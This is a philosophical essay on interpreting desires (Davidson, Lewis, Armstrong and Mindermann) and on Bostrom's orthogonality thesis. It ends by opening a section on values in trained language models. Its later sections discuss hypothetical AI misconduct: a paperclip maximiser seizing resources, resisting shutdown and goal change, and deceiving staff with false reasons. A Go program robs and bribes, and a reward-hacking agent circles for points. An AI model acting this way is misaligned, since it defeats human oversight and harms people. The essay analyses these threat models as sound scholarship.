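Davidson thinks that agreeing with people is a condition of understanding them at all, not something we discover after we understand them. In "Judging Interpersonal Interests", he imagines a woman who has to decide which of two buyers wants her house more. She already relies on her own values to find out what each buyer wants, so she can't bring them in only afterwards to compare the two. Davidson says that we don't choose these basic norms in any ordinary sense, since they direct our choices, whereas Hare thought that people ultimately have to choose their principles.

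Charity in interpretation is compatible with thinking badly of people. The woman may conclude that both buyers are greedy and dishonest, but she needs a good deal of common ground with them even to reach that conclusion.

In "The Objectivity of Values", Davidson argues that two people really disagree about a value only if they share criteria that determine who is right. If we can't explain their disagreement by ignorance or confusion, we have probably misinterpreted one of them. He therefore expects people who know the facts and fully understand one another to agree on their basic values, and he thinks value judgements are true or false in much the same way as factual ones.

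### How much agreement interpretation needs

Belief and desire are less alike than Davidson suggests. He says that the objects of our beliefs and values cause them. When rain causes a villager to believe that it is raining, a traveller standing beside him can see what his belief is about. But in a drought, the villager wants rain because there isn't any. The traveller learns this by watching him mend his water tank and clear the ditches, and she can do so even if she wants the weather to stay dry.

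The man with the pebbles would be just as easy to interpret. He counts the pebbles on his sill, finds six, takes one away and looks relieved. To conclude that he wants an odd number, we have to assume that he can count and knows what taking one away will do, but we don't have to care about odd numbers ourselves. Davidson can accept this, since he never says that we must agree about everything, and the man presumably also drinks when he is thirsty and keeps out of the way of buses. Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, argues that even someone who wants a saucer of mud could pass Davidson's test if his attitudes are coherent and he generally responds to the world as we take it to be.

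Caligula is a harder test, because he wants nothing except other people's suffering. Suppose we see him order a beating. He might believe that beatings cure fevers, but we assume he can see, as we can, that his victims are in pain and get no better. We then see him stop the beating when a victim faints and start it again when the man wakes up. We have worked out what Caligula wants by assuming that his beliefs are mostly true and that he takes sensible steps towards his goal, without having to find any goal we share with him.

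Lillehammer concludes that Davidson's argument supports agreement only about a limited range of basic values, most plausibly formal ones such as consistency. Communists, libertarians and the Taliban all believe in justice, but this shared belief does not settle what is just. Two well-informed people may even accept the same criterion and apply it differently. They might agree that it is right to compliment someone only if it will do him good, but disagree about what would do him good. Davidson accepted that some very difficult or unusual moral questions may have no clear answer.

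Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, asks for less agreement. He reduces charity to the rule that translators should attribute beliefs and practices they can explain. If the traveller learns that a child drowned in a well, she can explain why the villagers avoid it, even if she thinks it is now safe. This seems closer to what interpreters need, although they still have to know what sorts of things lead people to believe and want what they do.

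### Lewis on Karl

David Lewis, another American philosopher, gave the interpreter much more information. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and what would have caused what. He then asks how we could work out what Karl believes, desires and means.

Lewis thinks we also need principles for inferring Karl's beliefs and desires from these facts. One is a rationalisation principle, which requires the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl to make sense of his behaviour. If his arm goes up at an auction, perhaps he wants the rug and thinks raising his arm will get it. Lewis's version of charity is that Karl should believe and desire what we would in his place. He assumes that people share a method of learning from experience and a set of basic values,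 and that they differ because they have led different lives. If Karl grew up among people who told him that bats bring fever, we should expect him to believe it and to want bats kept out of the house.

Taken strictly, this principle excludes a bizarre basic desire, because it gives everyone the same basic values. Lewis's later version, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), is less strict and treats charity as a set of presumptions that evidence can overturn. He thinks we need these presumptions because, for any interpretation that fits a person's behaviour, we can construct a perverse one that fits equally well. We would normally say that Karl has a basic desire for a long life. But he might instead want a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. If Karl was born on a Thursday and knows it, his efforts to stay alive will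 not show which desire he has. Lewis would attribute the ordinary one because it is more reasonable and classifies lives in a more natural way.

This presumption lets us choose between interpretations that fit equally well, but we can set it aside when only a strange desire fits. Street's Indy schedules his painful dental work for Tuesdays, year after year, and doesn't regret it. If we say that he dislikes pain every day of the week, we will keep predicting his appointments wrongly. Under Lewis's later principle, we can say that Indy doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays, and that the man with the pebbles wants an odd number.

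The British philosopher Robert Williams developed this approach in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). On his account, the correct interpretation of someone is roughly the one that makes her most reasonable, given her experiences and how she is disposed to act. Being reasonable includes being consistent and responding well to evidence and to reasons for action. Attributing a bizarre desire to someone therefore counts against an interpretation, but every alternative may be worse. If we say the man with the pebbles doesn't care how many there are, his constant counting is harder to explain.

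Lewis's principles would achieve little if we could attribute any desire we liked. We could say that a man who walks into the sea in his suit wants to get his suit wet. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that in one kind of case anything Karl did would trivially confirm both charity and rationalisation. To avoid this, we need some idea of what people are likely to want before we look at what Karl does. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admits that he stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl isn't a unique being. Other people's behaviour can help us interpret Karl's, but we would have no such help with a creature that was the only one of its kind.

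Lewis didn't follow Davidson in deriving objective values from the conditions of interpretation. Lillehammer reports that Lewis called a Davidsonian account of mind and value "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true".

### Three explanations of the same choices

Computer scientists face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. They usually assume that people choose the best option, or at least better options more often than worse ones. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we could infer without such an assumption.

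They divide a person into two parts. Her *reward function*, R, represents what she wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. Her *planner*, p, includes all her skills and biases, and turns what she wants into behaviour. Together these produce her *policy*, π, which is what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π and has to infer R.

Suppose Mara faces the three choices below. The first number in each pair is the score for what she does, and the second is the score for the alternative.

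| Situation | What Mara does | The alternative | R | −R | No preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is thirsty | Drinks the water | Pours it away | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Her hand is near a flame | Pulls it back | Leaves it there | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Her son falls over | Picks him up | Steps over him | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Mara is rational and has reward function R, she always chooses the option with the higher score, so she drinks the water, pulls back her hand and picks up her son. If she has −R, she would rather burn her hand and leave her son on the ground. But if she is also anti-rational and always chooses the option with the lower score, she does the same things as before. She might also have no preferences and do all this from fixed habit. We can extend all three explanations to every situation she could face, so watching her for longer won't show which is right.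 Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy.

They prove more generally that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The short proof is to choose a planner that produces Mara's policy whatever she wants. We could then say that Mara has only ever wanted an odd number of pebbles on her sill, but is so bad at pursuing this that she drinks water and looks after her son instead.

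This would matter to anyone who wanted to help Mara. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a helper's failure by how far the result falls short of the best possible one. They cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which this shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall. Mara's behaviour alone can't rule out that reward function.

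### Why simplicity does not choose the natural explanation

Simplicity gives us little reason to prefer the ordinary explanation of Mara's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could specify both her planner and her reward function. Any pair that fits Mara must contain enough information to generate everything she does, so it can't be much simpler than her policy alone. The three explanations in the table are about as simple as possible, because each adds very little to the policy. To specify R, for example, we need only add an instruction to give 1 to whatever Mara does and 0 to everything else.

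We also can't use simplicity to choose between an explanation and its reverse. If a planner and reward function fit Mara's behaviour, we can reverse both by adding a few instructions. The reversed pair describes a woman who wants the opposite but behaves in the same way.

Even the rational agent in the table isn't an ordinary person, because she never makes a mistake. Suppose the real Mara books a holiday for the wrong week. According to R, that was the week she wanted. An ordinary explanation has to identify which of her actions were mistakes and how serious they were. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of what these people wanted would have to include its strength in each case. People also disagree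 about what is rational, and the same person may give different answers at different times. So the ordinary explanation probably needs a longer program than the explanations in the table, although Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this.

Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design one in which the single character "0" stood for the ordinary explanation of Mara. Armstrong and Mindermann set such languages aside as unreasonable, but they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also consider measures that count a program's running time, and argue that these don't solve the problem either.

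Davidson would reject some of these explanations before comparing their length. The anti-rational Mara supposedly wants to burn her hand, yet she has never done so, tried to or regretted missing the chance. If desires tend to make people pursue what they desire, it is hard to see why we should call this a desire. For the same reason, we can reject the idea that Mara wants only pebbles. So the theorem shows that to work out what Mara wants, we need some idea of what wanting is, as well as her behaviour and a preference for simplicity. It doesn't show that there is no fact about what she wants.

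But this idea isn't enough to settle more realistic cases. Suppose Mara smokes, and says every January that she is going to stop. Perhaps she wants to stop and can't, or perhaps she wants to smoke and is trying to please her doctor. Both explanations are coherent, and we would probably rely on what we know about smokers to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They conclude that we must share such assumptions, because we often agree about what someone else wants.

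They don't think the problem is hopeless. They see promise in a method that starts by assuming people are nearly rational and then adjusts for their systematic mistakes. This method is consistent with the theorem, because it adds the kind of assumption that the theorem shows we need.

### Looking inside

We might hope to avoid these assumptions by finding out how a person works inside. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand.

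Suppose we can read the program that Alice is following. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if the chance is above a half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and calls if the chance is below a half. We could tell from the program whether she wants to win or lose, even though her action would be the same. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this works only if labels such as "cards" and "chance of winning" mean what they seem to mean. A brain has no such labels. We would have to find out which parts of it responded to the cards and which to Bob, and we would be interpreting those parts much as the traveller interprets the villager.

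We could still learn a great deal by looking inside Mara. If we found a list of situations with one response beside each, we would have good evidence that she acted from fixed habits. If we found a process that scored the likely results of her actions and compared them before she moved, we would have evidence that she didn't. But we would still have to decide whether a high score meant that she wanted a result or wanted to avoid it. The obvious way to decide would be to see which results she pursued, assuming that she pursues what she wants.

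So access to the internal workings reduces the need for charity but doesn't remove it. Lewis thought we would need charity even if we knew every physical fact about Karl. According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to his essays, Davidson thought that knowing a computer's program was like knowing an organism's neurophysiology, and that neither would by itself entitle us to attribute thoughts. We would also need to know how the computer or organism had interacted with the world.

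### Whether alien values could exist unrecognised

Suppose visitors from another planet settle beside a lake and heat it by two degrees. When we break the heater, they repair it, and after we break it a third time, they put up a fence. We may not know why anyone would want a slightly warmer lake, but we can tell that they do. Their goal is strange to us, but we can recognise it because they seem to understand heaters and fences much as we do.

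Suppose that other visitors only drift about. They don't seem to respond to anything or aim at anything, and we never find a pattern in what they do. We would have no reason to say that they valued anything. Davidson goes further and holds that if we couldn't even in principle understand a creature in terms of our own beliefs and values, it would be "a creature without what we mean by 'thoughts'". He thinks that charity follows from what beliefs and desires are, so no other method of interpretation could succeed where it failed, and the drifting visitors would have no hidden values for us to miss.

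But perhaps two of the drifting visitors understand each other well. Each finds the other consistent and mostly right about their surroundings, by standards that the two of them share but we don't. It is hard to see why they would lack thoughts just because we can't interpret them. Davidson could reply that we have no grounds for saying that they understand each other unless we can interpret them too. This seems true, but they could still understand each other even if we had no grounds for saying so. Refusing to call their states "thoughts" wouldn't change anything about them either.

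The need for charity is therefore a better reason to think we couldn't identify wholly alien values than to think they couldn't exist. What we can identify may also change, as it did for the outsider who joined in a foreign community's rituals. Platts adds that trying to understand other people can show us that something we had always considered good was only an imagined good. If our great-grandchildren grew up among the drifting visitors, they might notice patterns we had missed and come to want some of the things the visitors want.

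## Whether an artificial agent could have any final goal

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an artificial mind need not care about food, injury or offspring, whereas we could guess that aliens who had evolved would care about such things. He finds it easy to conceive of a machine whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and he thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

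Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary".

### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not good judgement about what to aim for. Parfit thought it irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no side on this, because a man with that indifference could still be very good at planning when to have surgery. Bostrom's thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, since a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty for grasping such facts.

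The words "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A machine that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that the thesis concerns what is possible, not how easily engineers could give a very intelligent machine the goal they had chosen.

The orthogonality thesis fits with Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, but Bostrom doesn't rely on that view. Even if a belief about what is good can motivate, a strong enough desire for something else might override it. A highly intelligent machine might also never acquire such beliefs, or it might be so alien that it had nothing like our beliefs and desires.

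The best-known example is the *paperclip maximiser*, a machine whose only final goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. If put in charge of a factory, the machine would work out that it could make more paperclips with more steel, money and computing power, and that it would make fewer if anyone turned it off or gave it a different goal. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* says that intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being turned off. If the machine is capable enough, it may turn everything within reach into paperclips, including us, even if it doesn't dislike anyone.

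The orthogonality thesis contributes only the claim that great intelligence wouldn't by itself prevent the machine in this story from having such a goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis in this modest way: training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good. So if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident, before we release a system, that it won't seek power.

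### Armstrong's ideal agents

Stuart Armstrong defended the thesis in 2013, before his work with Mindermann on inferring what people want. As Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, points out, the thesis is false if we take it literally. An agent can't function if it takes twenty years each time it checks what its goal is, and an agent that wants to be less efficient is unlikely to become intelligent in the first place. He therefore defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any final goal that isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. His argument begins with agents that nobody could build:

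1. We can turn any goal that we can measure into a reward signal, which rewards an agent for bringing about what the goal requires.
2. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is about as good as any agent could be at obtaining reward, whatever the signal rewards.
3. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations. But we can imagine a similar agent, with unlimited resources, designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal here.
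4. If the design would work, then a highly intelligent machine with that goal is possible, even though its designer is not.

Anyone who denies the thesis must say that this designer would fail for some goal. Armstrong thinks they must also say that a highly motivated human society would fail, even with a million years and huge resources, and that such a society couldn't achieve the goal by its own efforts. He finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

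The example of the society shows only that intelligence can serve a strange goal, which few critics deny. Suppose a tyrant threatens to kill us all unless we fill the Sahara with paperclips. We would probably become very good at making them, but our final goal would be to stay alive. The example doesn't show that an intelligent agent could have making paperclips as its final goal, unless we treat the whole society as a single agent and ignore why its members cooperate.

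Which agents could exist is a separate question from which ones we are likely to build. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that one defence of the orthogonality thesis argues only against the view that all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals. A critic could make the weaker claim that most of them would. Armstrong himself says that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning not to count on intelligence to produce good goals.

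### Two senses of "intelligence"

AIXI can't reconsider what it gets rewarded for. Some critics think that this disqualifies it as an example of the kind of intelligence we should worry about. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would be unable to control it.
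2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means *general* intelligence, the human kind but more of it, and in the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, skill in achieving a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

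Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. To be dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Neither thought is about a position on the board. They ask why a machine that can think beyond the game couldn't also realise that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think defenders of the usual argument draw an arbitrary line between the thoughts the machine can have and those it can't.

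Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine could consider all these thoughts but wouldn't accept them all. Intelligence involves rejecting falsehoods as well as finding truths, so a more intelligent machine would be less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better if it doesn't change the number of wins.

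Häggström also explains why a paperclip maximiser would rarely change its goal. To judge whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should normally keep its current goal. He allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers a mountain-sized heap of paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

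His claim about "better" is the weaker part of this reply, because a machine could understand what we mean by "better", agree that keeping promises is better in our sense, and not care. It would be changing the subject if it used "better" to mean "wins more games", like Foot's committee member who says "best" and means best for himself, but it need not use the word that way.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, relies on this simpler answer. The thesis is that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics and have no motive to act on them. Dung illustrates the stability of goals with a footballer who wants his team to win. If he came to want something else, he might join the opposing side, so given his present goal, he should avoid the change.

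Müller and Cannon could still object that people do reconsider what they live for, and sometimes change it. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't entirely convincing, because a hunger striker can decide that a cause matters more than eating. Dung suggests more plausibly that intelligence and goals could be connected in humans but separate in machines. If so, the charge of ambiguity is much weaker. "Superintelligence" can mean general intelligence in both premises, as long as an agent can be able to reflect on a goal without being disposed to replace it.

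### Learning right and wrong with everything else

A critic can accept that caring is different from understanding and still doubt that a machine could easily acquire one without the other. Peter Railton suggests that the two may develop together. His *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately to them. In a passage that Dung quotes, Railton considers the possibility that this capacity shares a root with responsiveness to evidence. If so, it would be hard to remove from a highly intelligent system without seriously damaging the system's other abilities.

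Railton draws partly on evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. He doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his view is compatible with Bostrom's thesis as stated. But if he is right, an immoral superintelligence would be an unusual failure.

The suggestion is most plausible for the *detecting* half of this sensitivity. A machine that runs a hospital ward has to learn what frightens patients and what they count as a broken promise, or it will keep misjudging what they do. But a confidence trickster needs to know these things too. He notices a widow's loneliness as quickly as her friends do, but responds by asking about her savings. Railton would say that this response isn't appropriate. The trickster's case suggests that learning to detect such things doesn't necessarily lead an agent to respond to them appropriately.

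In a related argument, Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn to produce text that people would find plausible, and he thinks they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He says that a language model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

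This claim concerns what one kind of system does by default, whereas Bostrom's thesis concerns what is possible. Human writing also contains the plans of murderers and villains, so a machine that learns from it needn't reject such plans. Even a machine that learnt our values perfectly might learn our mistakes. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad consider what evolutionary debunking arguments imply for AI. These arguments question our moral beliefs because natural selection shaped them. Street is one of the best-known philosophers to use such arguments.

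Heylighen also thinks a single-minded maximiser couldn't be very intelligent. Any agent faces the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without examining everything. A machine that tried to remove all obstacles to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, then every way of dealing with each, then how these remedies affect one another. No computer could finish. Heylighen believes living things cope because they have many values, often in conflict, which direct their attention to what matters.

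Heylighen seems right that nothing could calculate the best possible plan for making paperclips, but a dangerous machine wouldn't need the best plan. It could use rules of thumb, just as a chess program ignores most legal moves but still aims only to win. Some recent writers go further. Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, calls the paperclip maximiser a logical contradiction. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) instead takes Bostrom's side. It separates intelligence from the ability to question a goal, which it calls "wisdom", so an intelligent machine can still lack wisdom.

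### Whether a goal can be a brute fact

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig uses the term "finality argument" for the claim that a rational agent never changes its final goal, because any change would make it less likely to achieve that goal. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he argues that the argument wrongly separates an agent's goals from its understanding of the world.

He begins with a puzzle from the philosopher Steve Petersen. A paperclip maximiser has turned all the paper in the universe, and everyone who could use a paperclip, into more bits of bent wire. It isn't clear that these are still paperclips. Kovesi would probably say they aren't, since nobody is left with papers to hold together. A machine that came to agree might stop making them well before this point.

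The stationery firm could avoid the puzzle by specifying the alloy, shape and size of the wire and leaving out what it is for. Totschnig replies that technical terms also depend on theories, which may turn out to be wrong. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If someone had ordered us to collect it, we wouldn't know what to do. He therefore expects an intelligent machine to reinterpret its instructions as it learns, in ways we can't predict.

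The point about reinterpretation is a good one for goals stated in words. It matters less if the machine acts to raise a total that goes up whenever a scanner registers the right shape, because the scanner will keep counting however the machine interprets "paperclip". A reinterpreted goal also might be no better for us than the original. Totschnig accepts part of this. He thinks we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser, but also that we can't hope for a superintelligence that stays under our control.

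Totschnig's more ambitious argument bears directly on whether basic principles can be brute. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, and so would know that "a goal is not a brute fact". On his view, a goal gets its authority from some value or principle behind it, and is irrelevant without one. He concludes that the machine wouldn't make paperclips merely because somebody had told it to.

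But by Hume's regress, a machine's reasons must also end somewhere, and Totschnig hasn't shown that they can't end with making paperclips. In an earlier paper, he considered four possible sources of value: the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will. He argued that a machine would probably change its original goal after finding value in any of them. That is plausible if there are objective values and the machine cares about them. But if its values come from its own will, it may examine its will and find that it wants to make paperclips. Totschnig needs either something like Korsgaard's argument that every agent must value humanity or a form of moral realism.

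### If there are moral facts

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory he generally defends. Häggström (2021) says that realism alone wouldn't save us from the paperclip maximiser. For that, moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and discovering them would have to compel it to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

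Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order, but admits that his argument for stable goals assumes it is false. If it were true, perhaps nothing intelligent could keep paperclips as a final goal. He also describes a middle possibility, which Armstrong suggested to him. A machine's goals may change over time until they settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they could settle on almost anything, and if the Tall Order is right, only on morality. The middle possibility is that there might be a limited number of end points, some good for us and others terrible.

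In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, Bentham's Bulldog (2023) makes a simple realist argument that a machine much smarter than any human would know there can't be married bachelors, so it should also see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. Richard Chappell replied in a comment that intelligence makes our views more coherent, but false moral views can be perfectly coherent. A machine that starts with the wrong values might therefore reason flawlessly and never reach the right ones. Chappell is himself sympathetic to Parfit's view that some preferences are objectively crazy, so a realist needn't reject the orthogonality thesis.

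The last part of the Tall Order, that knowing the moral truth would compel a machine to act on it, resembles *moral internalism*. In its strong form, this is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. So if realism and strong internalism together guaranteed that a superintelligence would be moral, the guarantee would rest on fairly popular views.

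Dung argues that they guarantee no such thing. Internalists have long had to deal with *amoralists*, people who can give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist accepts that a professor of ethics could be like this, but denies that he sincerely judges that he ought to do what he recommends. Perhaps he uses "ought" to report what other people call their duty.

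If strong internalism is true, a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips hasn't made a genuine moral judgement. Dung describes this conclusion as "not comforting." It limits what we can correctly call a moral judgement without limiting what the machine can do.

This seems to decisively answer anyone who argues from internalism alone. A realist could still hold that moral facts motivate whoever grasps them to some degree, as seeing a cliff edge makes people step back. But this would be a claim about what causes agents to act, not about the meaning of "judgement", and it would need evidence. Bostrom could also repeat that a machine might fail to grasp such facts and still plan extremely well.

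### What training with rewards shows

Dung thinks a successful objection to the thesis would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He finds some evidence against such a requirement in *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards. Designers choose a reward function, which assigns the rewards, and training changes the system so that it collects more of them.

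Dung says that engineers can train a system to become very good at collecting the reward for more or less any reward function. Even a large model capable of sophisticated processing can learn to pursue something as simple as the score in a video game. When the reward doesn't match what the designers wanted, a system capable of superhuman play may become very good at something pointless, such as moving in circles indefinitely to collect points instead of playing the game as intended.

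Dung mentions some limits to this argument. Training may fail if rewards are too rare. Nobody knows whether a wide variety of reward functions could produce the ability to handle many complex real-world tasks, as a superintelligence would need to. If only a few could, the thesis would be less secure for superintelligence, where it matters most. The argument also may not extend to systems trained in other ways, and some philosophers doubt that certain systems of this kind have goals at all.

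The argument also assumes that the reward function determines the system's final goal, which isn't obvious. A dog whose owner gives it a biscuit for sitting may end up wanting biscuits, its owner's approval, or just to sit. We can infer from the biscuits what the owner encouraged, but not which of these goals the dog now has. Similarly, even the people who chose a machine's rewards may not know what goal they have produced, but that is no reason to expect an intelligent machine to be moral.

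### Steering, wanting and judging good

The phrase "final goal" can mean three things, and the arguments of Foot, Anscombe and Davidson apply differently to each. Suppose the stationery firm's machine loses its steel supplier and finds another. When the new supplier raises its prices, the machine starts melting down railings, and when the staff cut off the electricity, it switches on a generator it bought months ago. The machine *steers* towards paperclips, since the world ends up with more of them whatever happens. Armstrong uses "goal" in roughly this sense when he says, informally, that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions.

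Whether the machine *wants* paperclips, as a person wants breakfast, is a further question, and whether it *judges them good* is another. To judge them good, it would have to apply an evaluation that it could apply correctly or incorrectly. A thermostat steers towards a temperature, but few people would say it judges 20 degrees to be good.

Foot's public criteria apply to moral judgements. If the machine says that there is a duty to make paperclips but can't connect this with any good or harm, it hasn't made a moral judgement, however firmly it insists. It could meet her condition by explaining that a hospital needs paperclips to keep its patients' records together. But a machine that had read enough could also say this merely to stop the staff from turning it off. To tell the difference, we would have to find out whether the hospital's needs affected what the machine did. Hare's test would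 be easier to meet, since the machine might prescribe making paperclips for everyone and act accordingly. Neither philosopher gives us a reason to think that the machine would stop making paperclips.

Anscombe's argument is about wanting, so we can ask the machine what the paperclips are for. If it sees nothing good about them, it doesn't want them in her sense, any more than the man wants his saucer of mud. Lenman would reply that we know exactly what the machine wants but can't see the point of it. On either view, the machine is much like Quinn's radio man, but good at planning. It would still make paperclips even if, as Quinn would say, its disposition gives it no reason to.

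Davidson's argument from charity does not seem to refute the thesis, even though it requires shared values. We could interpret the paperclip machine as easily as Caligula, by assuming that it can tell steel from wood and takes sensible steps towards its goal. If Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, it would also share our concern for having resources and not being interrupted. Davidson could object that these are only means and that we must share some final values as well, but nothing in the machine's behaviour seems to require that.

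A machine whose goal we couldn't identify at all would be a better example for Davidson. He would say that it had no thoughts, and he might be right, but we could still measure its effects, such as how fast it was using up the world's copper.

Korsgaard's argument leads to a similar result. If every genuine agent must value humanity, then a machine that doesn't is either inconsistent or not a genuine agent. If it isn't a genuine agent, it would be what Enoch calls a shmagent, something that resembles an agent but lacks the commitments agency requires, and it wouldn't need reasons from us before it acts.

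### Why a machine that values nothing could be dangerous

These arguments refute the orthogonality thesis only if having a final goal means wanting something in Anscombe's sense or judging it good by shared criteria. Bostrom doesn't use "final goal" so strictly. He says we could speak more neutrally of an "optimization process", and warns that a system can fail to meet substantial normative standards and still be very powerful.

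Armstrong remarks that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die. The trigger doesn't want their deaths or judge them to be good, but that doesn't reassure anyone. Even Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable machine with purely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

The distinction affects how we should deal with such a machine. If it judged paperclips good because of a false belief about hospitals, we could show it evidence that the belief is false. If it had many wants, we might find something to offer it. But if it only steers toward making paperclips, telling it that they are worthless would have no effect, and we would do better to cut off its supplies.

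A thermostat is harmless mainly because it can do only one thing. The paperclip machine has to predict what people will do, notice when a plan has failed and work out what is relevant in situations that nobody foresaw. Railton suspects that nothing could learn to do all this without also coming to care about some of what we care about. If he is right, that is a much better reason to doubt that paperclips could be the machine's final goal than anything in the meaning of "duty", "want" or "thought". But this is a claim about how minds develop, and we can't settle it by asking what should count as a mind.

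## What values trained language models acquire

Large language models provide some evidence about Railton's suspicion, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing and researchers can question them thousands of times. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict how text continues. Its developer then *fine-tunes* it on a smaller set of examples, such as helpful answers to questions, and usually rewards good answers through reinforcement learning.

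If the values that come out of this process are arbitrary, models from different companies needn't have much in common, and a model trained to do one bad thing should do that thing and otherwise behave as before. But if human writing shapes the values, models should resemble one another, and changing one value should also change the others that go with it in people, or at least in stories about people.

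### Whether a model's choices are consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". Their list of 500 outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, so that a model that tended to answer "A" regardless of the outcomes would be counted as indifferent.

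They then looked for a set of numbers that would account for all of a model's choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some wavering. The chance that the model prefers x to y is then:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

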